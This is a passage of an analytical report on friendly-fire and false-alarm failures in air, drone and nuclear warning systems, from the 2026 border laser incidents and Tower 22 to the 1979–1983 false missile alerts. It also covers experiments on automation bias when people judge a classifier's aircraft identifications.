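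The danger to airliners came from the beam, so the closure would have made just as much sense if the target had been a real cartel drone. The agencies disagreed about whether the law required the FAA's consent. A Pentagon nominee told senators that it did not, and that 14 months of coordination had preceded the event. *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration's Failures* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, points out that the same law requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace first. The FAA said that the Pentagon had not given it the data to do so.

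### The border agency's own drone

On 25 or 26 February (accounts differ), soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* reports that CBP had launched it without telling the military's border task force. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft.

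This time the soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone but were wrong about who owned it. A sharper camera would have helped only if CBP's drones looked different from smugglers' drones and the soldiers knew the difference. A message from CBP before take-off would have helped whether or not the soldiers could tell the drones apart.

One of DefenseScoop's sources said the military had coordinated its use of the weapon with the FAA. That may well be true, but such coordination would not have prevented the mistake. The FAA was concerned with keeping other aircraft out of the beam, and it could have warned the soldiers about CBP's drone only if CBP had told it about the flight.

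Guidance that the defence secretary signed on 8 December 2025, eleven weeks earlier, already allowed the Pentagon to share its drone tracks and sensor data with Homeland Security. But it did not require the Pentagon to do so, and the information missing at Fort Hancock had to come from CBP. Altman reports that the same guidance dropped a rule that had confined commanders' drone defences to the area inside a base's fence. A larger defended area gives commanders more time to respond, but it also makes their crews more likely to encounter another agency's drone.

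### Investigations, a safety test and new agreements

In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA had acknowledged serious failures between their agencies at a classified briefing on 4 March. She wrote that the first use of the laser had probably broken the law. Duckworth asked three inspectors general for a joint investigation, and in June a House committee adopted an amendment requiring a Pentagon report on the El Paso closure (Lopez, 2026, in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

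None of this appears to have led to a published inquiry by early December 2026, so it is still unclear what either crew saw on its screens, how long it had to decide and whether anyone tried to contact the drone's operator. The public knows far more about what the crew of Vincennes saw in 1988.

The FAA and the Pentagon moved faster on the danger to airliners. On 7 and 8 March they tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) describes two main trials:

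- Testers fired the laser for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, at the weapon's maximum effective range. Officials said the trial showed a lack of damage. It is weaker evidence about an airliner much closer to the laser.
- They flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether an automatic shut-off would block the laser when it picked up an aircraft's signals. Officials said it did.

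The shut-off also worked once in an encounter that the testers had not planned. An aircraft on its way to Albuquerque came within the same one-degree angle as a simulated target, and the shut-off locked the laser, according to DroneXL (2026). The laser was not firing and could not have reached the aircraft. The unplanned encounter is more convincing evidence than a rehearsed trial, but it is a single case.

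On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon and concluded that the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to release the agreement's text. Its deputy director, Colonel Scott McLellan, said the laser had also held fire for friendly and unknown aircraft in the tests, but did not explain how it recognised them. A shut-off that responds to an aircraft's signals can protect an airliner with a working transponder, but not a balloon, which sends no signals. It would protect a government drone only if the drone sent a signal the laser could recognise.

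Troops resumed using the laser on the border on 25 August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. The military said suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75%, though officials admitted that smugglers might have changed their routes (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). Even if the laser caused the whole drop, the figure measures deterrence and does not show how many of the 11 drones belonged to smugglers.

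In October the FAA banned unauthorised drones within one nautical mile north of the entire Mexican border, up to 400 feet above the ground. The ban should keep hobbyists away, so a drone that soldiers see is more likely to be a smuggler's. But it could still be a government drone, and soldiers who expect only smugglers may be quicker to fire on it.

On 9 November five departments signed a memorandum on drone defences. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA will assess proposed systems quickly and can restrict airspace if it thinks a system needs further precautions. In Shepardson's *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats* (2026), an FAA official said the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests for coordination and could handle familiar systems within 24 hours. These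 terms address what went wrong at El Paso. The published summary mentions no requirement for agencies to tell nearby crews about their own drones, and the lack of such a warning was the failure at Fort Hancock.

### The drone that hit Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. Early on 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

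The explanation changed twice. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two officials who said the defenders might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time. In early February, other officials said the drone had probably flown too low for anyone to detect (The Spokesman-Review), in which case the defenders could not have mistaken it for a friendly aircraft.

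The Army's full investigation supported neither version. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a heavily redacted copy, reports that the base's radar did show an unknown object. At 5:30 the watch crew saw the American drone finish its flight. A minute later the unknown object appeared to the south, but the crew and their surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object before it exploded at 5:35.

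Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the attack drone. They remembered two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter, but it is unclear whether one of these was the drone. The American drone contributed to the failure by drawing the crew's attention, but the investigation did not find that anyone had labelled the attack drone friendly.

The base's equipment made the error more likely. Its radars did not indicate whether an object was a drone, and Army headquarters for the region had refused a request for a better radar. An airman who had served there the year before told The Intercept (2024) that another radar was broken 80% of the time. Headquarters had also refused to provide a system that could shoot drones down, because it had only one available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The base had to rely on electronic defences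 that disable drones or throw them off course.

But the crew could have told everyone to take cover. They had about four minutes, and a warning of a possible drone attack had reached the base some 90 minutes earlier. Investigators found that the crew were confused about who was responsible for what and did not feel they had the authority to make important decisions. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the night shift, which lasted 12 hours. The Army later cut the shift to eight hours, sent more leaders to the base and added training. It has not published results showing whether crews now assess unknown tracks more reliably.

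### Why a different threshold would not be enough

Requiring stronger evidence before firing is a natural response to Fort Hancock, but it would cause crews to miss more hostile drones unless they also got better at telling objects apart. Without that improvement, reacting to weaker evidence, a natural response to Tower 22, would cause them to fire on more friendly or harmless objects.

Suppose 10 attack drones and 1,000 harmless objects pass a base, and software gives each one a threat score. The harmless objects' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With poor identification, the attack drones' scores have the same spread but a mean of 1, so the two groups overlap heavily. With better identification, the drones' mean score is 3. The crew reacts to every object above a chosen score.

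| Attack drones caught, out of 10 | False alarms with poor identification | False alarms with better identification |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 611 | 43 |
| 5 | 159 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |

With poor identification, the crew can cut its false alarms from 611 to 11 only by missing nine of the ten attackers. Better identification lets the crew catch nine attackers with 43 false alarms. The figures are invented, but any two overlapping groups produce the same kind of trade-off.

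At Tower 22, a lower threshold would have made no difference if nobody looked at the track. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers could have had a perfect score for "drone" and still been wrong about who owned it.

The threshold should also depend on the response. If failing to warn people of an attack does 200 times as much harm as sending everyone to the bunkers needlessly, the formula for firing gives a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.5%, for sounding the alarm. A crew could therefore be right to sound the alarm for an object it shouldn't shoot at. But if a base woke its 350 people for every large bird, its soldiers would soon be exhausted and ignore the alarm.

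### Advance notice, shared tracks and jamming

Advance notice is the best-supported remedy for shootdowns like the one at Fort Hancock, because the lack of notice was a direct cause there and giving notice requires no new technology. But this support comes from one incident, and no agency has published counts of such shootdowns before and after a notice rule. Notice would not have helped with the balloon, which had no operator to contact.

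When a drone takes off late or leaves its planned route, its live position would be more useful than a notice of the flight. Live positions also help a crew notice objects they can't account for. The crew at Tower 22 knew where their own drone was, so a second object could not have been that drone. Someone still had to ask what it was, and the crew were busy watching the landing. Software could prompt them by marking every track that matches no known flight. The idea is reasonable, but neither the border agencies nor the Army has released a trial of it.

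Jamming, which disrupts a drone's radio link or navigation, is less destructive than a laser, so a friendly drone that turns back can fly again. An Army commander on the border saw an advantage in the laser because a drone it destroys cannot return. Ryan reports that the military had already been using jamming to send some drones back towards their operators, and that officials counted about 300 suspected cartel drones stopped between January and early September. Officials have not said how many drones they jammed by mistake. Jamming can disturb other aircraft's navigation. It may not stop a drone on a programmed route, and Tower 22 had only electronic defences.

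More data may come from local police, who gained wider powers against drones under a December 2025 law. A federal rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires officers to train in person before they may interfere with a drone in flight, and it also covers airspace approval and immediate notice to air traffic control. The American Association of Airport Executives' *Security Policy Alert* (2026) lists what each police agency must report twice a year, including total operations, actions against drones and lessons learned. The list has no separate entry for drones that officers misidentified.

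## False warnings of nuclear attack that did not lead to a response, 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. They showed two more false attacks in June 1980, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported missiles coming from the United States. Neither country responded with nuclear weapons. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, the people on duty received false automated reports of incoming missiles, but most of them had other evidence to compare the reports with and could take precautions that harmed nobody.

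### Satellites, radars and conferences

After the June 1980 alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later.

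Infrared sensors and radars respond to different physical effects, so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. An infrared satellite would have detected no hot exhaust. Using both kinds of sensor comes close to the independent second check that removed most false alarms in the invented example at the start.

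Four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) had one inside a mountain in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were in the Pentagon and at a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites and the main coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other posts.

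When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. If they could not rule out a threat, they brought in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each level:

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
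| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | 0 |

About one possible threat in 37 reached the second level, the threat assessment conference. Possible threats rose from an average of 6.5 a month in 1979 to 11.5 a month in the first half of 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, says staff had contained the alarm below that level.

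Computers could not launch weapons in response to a warning. Strategic Air Command (SAC) could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines, because a missile from a nearby submarine might otherwise destroy the bombers on the ground. The bombers could attack only on further orders from senior civilian and military leaders.

Waiting helped in two of the four threat assessment conferences. Early on 3 October 1979, one radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered calling in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), William Odom, the national security adviser's military assistant, described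 listening to the call and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Hart and Goldwater attribute that alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that this explanation now seemed less likely, and that the software should have recognised a falling object anyway.

A warning in March 1980 was triggered by real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Based on early tracking data for one missile, the possible impact points included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific. By then the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call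 on Missile Warning*.

### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

The November alarm looked more convincing because the data came from a simulated Soviet attack. Part of a test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning system, which sent it to the other command posts. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. A heading from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles.

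*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working but showed no launches or missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the staff dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the data appeared.

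Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a telegram for briefing allies, says that none of the fighters carried nuclear weapons. Brown told President Jimmy Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. According to Gulf News, The New York Times reported at the time that missile bases had gone on "low level alert", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

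After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, repeats a common and more definite account, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

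One false alarm may have come closer to reaching the president than the record of conferences suggests. In a memoir, former defence secretary Robert Gates writes that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

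The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June better. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, an adviser outside the formal conferences nearly asked the president to decide how to respond to a false warning, and stopped because other sensors had again not confirmed the attack.

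### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

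The display cleared, but six minutes after the first warning it showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began showing 200 missiles. Soon it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

By then all four command posts thought the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, such a conference also set off preparations for war. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The president's command aircraft had taxied into position and held there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

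NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and installed a software check to catch the error. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

Investigators traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines continuously by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

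The staff rejected the June 1980 warnings because the sensors had detected no missiles, the missile numbers on the displays followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A simulated attack, like the one displayed in November 1979, can be consistent and appear at every post at once, so staff have to rely mainly on the sensors to recognise that it is false.

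### Petrov's decision, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system signalled that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles (five, according to Gulf News). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said he took about five minutes to decide.

Petrov had much less evidence than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles from the United States until they rose above the horizon, so at first the lack of a detection proved little. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not the five reported, and he distrusted the new warning system. The radars still showed nothing when missiles should have come into view. Soviet investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high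 clouds.

General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and received Petrov's report, made the incident public in the 1990s, so Petrov is not the only source for the alarm itself. But accounts of Petrov's reasoning, his doubts and the five minutes come almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. In a 2013 BBC interview he put the odds at 50-50 and said his superiors were lucky he was on duty that night.

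It is also uncertain what would have happened if Petrov had reported the attack as real. He did not control any missiles, and senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody would have ordered a launch on the evidence of a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the United States also had a rule of seeking confirmation. Public accounts do not establish whether any Soviet forces went on alert.

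### Repairs and later false alarms

After November 1979 NORAD required advance notice of tests on the live system, but test data still entered it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more failures in March 1980. On 5 March, a radar station's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line, so they recognised the error at once. No forces reacted to either event.

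The more lasting repairs followed the June alarms:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Staff tested software on the live system | A separate test facility, which cost $16 million and began work in September 1980 |
| Line tests used the format of an attack warning | Ordinary test messages with no place for a number of missiles |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of those messages, and an alarm whenever the system sends a real warning |
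| Nothing detected a message that changed on the way out | Software that compares the outgoing message with the original data |
| SAC alerted its crews on any sign of attack | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |

The last of these changes helps even if the others fail, because crews no longer start the bombers' engines on the strength of a NORAD message alone, which may be false. The change would also slow the response to a real attack.

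It is much less clear whether false alarms became rarer. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier failures but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony gave no yearly counts. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. If so, the repairs were better at containing false warnings than at preventing them, but Blair's remark is weak evidence without figures.

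Bowsher also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed some data differently, so the same sensor readings could produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980 and removed about half the differences by 1985. Until it removed the rest, a disagreement between command posts could mean either a false warning or a real attack that their computers had interpreted differently.

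### Human judgement, tension and luck

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had corrected the machines' errors and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Bowsher, however, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

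The American staff judged well, but they had good evidence. Brown wrote that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensors showed no sign of an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source of information. The American cases therefore support giving people independent information more than they support relying on human judgement alone. Petrov's case supports relying on judgement more strongly, but much of the evidence for it is his own testimony.

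The record is also too short to justify Brown's "no chance". If staff had a 2% chance of wrongly treating each possible threat as a real attack, they would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 147 of them without an error. For the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, even a 50% chance of error on each would leave about a 6% chance of no errors. A country needs a far lower error rate than either of these.

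Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same false alarms could have turned out worse during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. Wright also thinks that low tension made staff sceptical in 1979. Relations were worse in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and worse still in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. The false alarms in those two months still ended safely, so low tension was not necessary for a safe outcome. But the June displays were implausible, and the 1983 alarm showed only a few missiles. Nobody has had to deal with a false attack as convincing as the one in November 1979 during a crisis.

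The 147 possible threats arose over about 13,100 hours. If they came at random, the chance that one would begin during a given half-hour false alarm was about 1 in 180. Most would not have resembled the false attack closely enough to seem to confirm it, so Sagan's coincidence was unlikely in quiet times. In a crisis, however, both sides might move forces and test weapons more often, and staff would be more inclined to read an ambiguous detection as confirmation.

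Besides containing false alarms, staff must be able to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion after staff had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about such events. Since no attack came, the record cannot show how often the staff would have missed one.

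### Why extra minutes helped

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, which left time to wait for radars to confirm or contradict the satellites. Gettysburg's crew had little more than a minute. But time alone does not explain why the ships fired and the nuclear forces did not. The crew of Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for about seven minutes, longer than it took to dismiss the false warning of November 1979, and never made an effective independent check of the aircraft's identity.

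A ship has to shoot down a missile before it hits, but firing nuclear missiles in retaliation does not stop the ones already on their way. A government can therefore wait for more evidence as long as enough of its weapons will survive, for example on submarines. Meanwhile, it can protect its bombers by starting their engines, or even by sending them into the air and calling them back later. A very weak warning can justify these precautions even when it is far from enough to justify a launch.

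Two things reduced this advantage. Missiles from submarines off the coast could arrive in well under 30 minutes, and Blair argues that waiting for confirmation became a weaker safeguard after American war plans began to include an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. A government that wants to fire its land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them faces a deadline much like that of a ship's crew. Brzezinski put the president's time to decide at three to seven minutes.

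Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s because of this fear. A few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the country's missiles under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with its leaders. This gave those officers enormous power, but it may also have given leaders a reason to wait during a doubtful warning, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

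Precautions could also alarm the other side. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign, while Shulman thought Washington could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An American defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

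## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's mistakes

Most rules for autonomous weapons expect a human supervisor to notice when the computer is wrong and hold back, as the duty officers did when they dismissed the false nuclear warnings. The Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 could also have held back. Two recent experiments test how often people catch such errors. In a task like an air defence crew's, participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, with advice that may be wrong.

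### Trusting too much, too little, or not looking

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the CSET study that compared Patriot and Aegis crews, describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A person may follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission), as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, or may fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

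The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. The classifier in the opening example flagged 9.9 hostile and 100 harmless tracks. A supervisor who rejects 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the correct alarms saves 90 harmless aircraft but lets about two more attackers through.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. This overstates what Aegis could do, since it left the identification to the crew. The crew misread or overlooked good data, which is a different mistake from rejecting a machine's good advice.

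Supervisors can also stop paying attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

Cars provide more recent evidence, because drivers now supervise software that seldom needs their help. Before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged. Tesla added more prominent alerts to two million cars in December 2023. Four months later the regulators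 opened an investigation that also covered the new software, so more alerts are probably not enough.

### Nine thousand amateurs identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

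Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail showed which side an aircraft belonged to.

1. In five practice rounds, participants had no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features partly or completely hidden.
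3. They then received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds no advice came.
4. Participants who had received advice could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would have learned its limits. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, they estimated that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose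 to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top.

The rise is small but statistically clear. The fall is less certain because the published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the coefficients give about 19%, so the most knowledgeable participants probably relied on AI about as much as the least knowledgeable did.

Confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had made no mistakes in practice did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong. The description of how this particular algorithm had been tested mainly influenced people who already trusted AI.

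The study's main weakness is that it treats changing an answer as a sign of reliance, whether or not the change was wise. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. The results are therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of who trusts it too much.

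### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring over-reliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory international relations course and earned a very small amount of course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

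The study tested two opposite hypotheses about automation bias. One was that cadets would follow wrong advice more often than the public, because officers are used to working fast and relying on machines. The other was that cadets would follow it less often, because West Point teaches them about AI and its limits. A third hypothesis was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public in either case.

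The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

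The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. If anything, this understates the difference, because only people whose first answer is right can make this mistake, and the cadets were probably right more often to begin with.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds, would have had about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it appears to cover nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as having rejected correct advice. This way of counting may explain the study's conclusion that the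 cadets were as averse to good advice as the public was.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, without an explanation, but the cadets' rate is lower than the public's in both sets of figures.

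### Did military training make the difference?

The study cannot show that it did, as the researchers acknowledge, because the cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. They were all American, 72% were men, and they took the survey after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They were also much better at the task, and someone who can recognise the aircraft has less need of advice.

The cadets still had a clear advantage after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment cannot remove its influence completely. Knowledge of AI, the central idea of the 2023 survey, did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' AI lessons are less likely to explain their result. Skill at the task, effort or some other part of their education might explain it equally well. A stronger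 test would give the training to a random half of a group of cadets and compare the two halves.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and whole teams. The nearest evidence from serving crews is older. Naval officers in the TADMUS programme worked through realistic scenarios under pressure, and Hawley's team tried out a course with soldiers from a Patriot unit, but neither project measured how often people reject a wrong label from a computer.

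### What a short survey can show about a control room

In the survey, the researchers chose at random who advised each participant and whether the advice was right, so they can be fairly sure that the advice caused the changes in answers. An investigation of a real shootdown cannot establish cause as clearly.

The task differs from air defence in several ways that probably make automation bias look milder than it is:

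- Participants committed themselves to an answer before hearing the AI's. A Patriot crew sees the computer's label first.
- The AI was often wrong. A real classifier may be right for months, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate.
- In the easier rounds, the picture held everything needed to check the advice. The crew of the Tornado's attackers had little beyond the radar track that had misled the software and an IFF query that got no reply.
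- A wrong answer cost nothing. A crew that wrongly rejects a missile warning may die.

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey and had to answer every few seconds, so it provides no evidence about vigilance. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to reconsider in the rounds without advice.

Members of a real crew, however, have trained on their own equipment and have colleagues who may notice a mistake. Both should help, although colleagues who repeat one another can make matters worse, as they did on the USS Vincennes.

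A possible remedy is to have operators judge a track from its speed, height and origin before they see the computer's label, so that their agreement is closer to an independent check. Neither experiment compared this order with the reverse. Operators would not have time to do this against a missile seconds away, but it might be practical for aircraft at long range.

### What American rules ask of the supervisor

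The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition.

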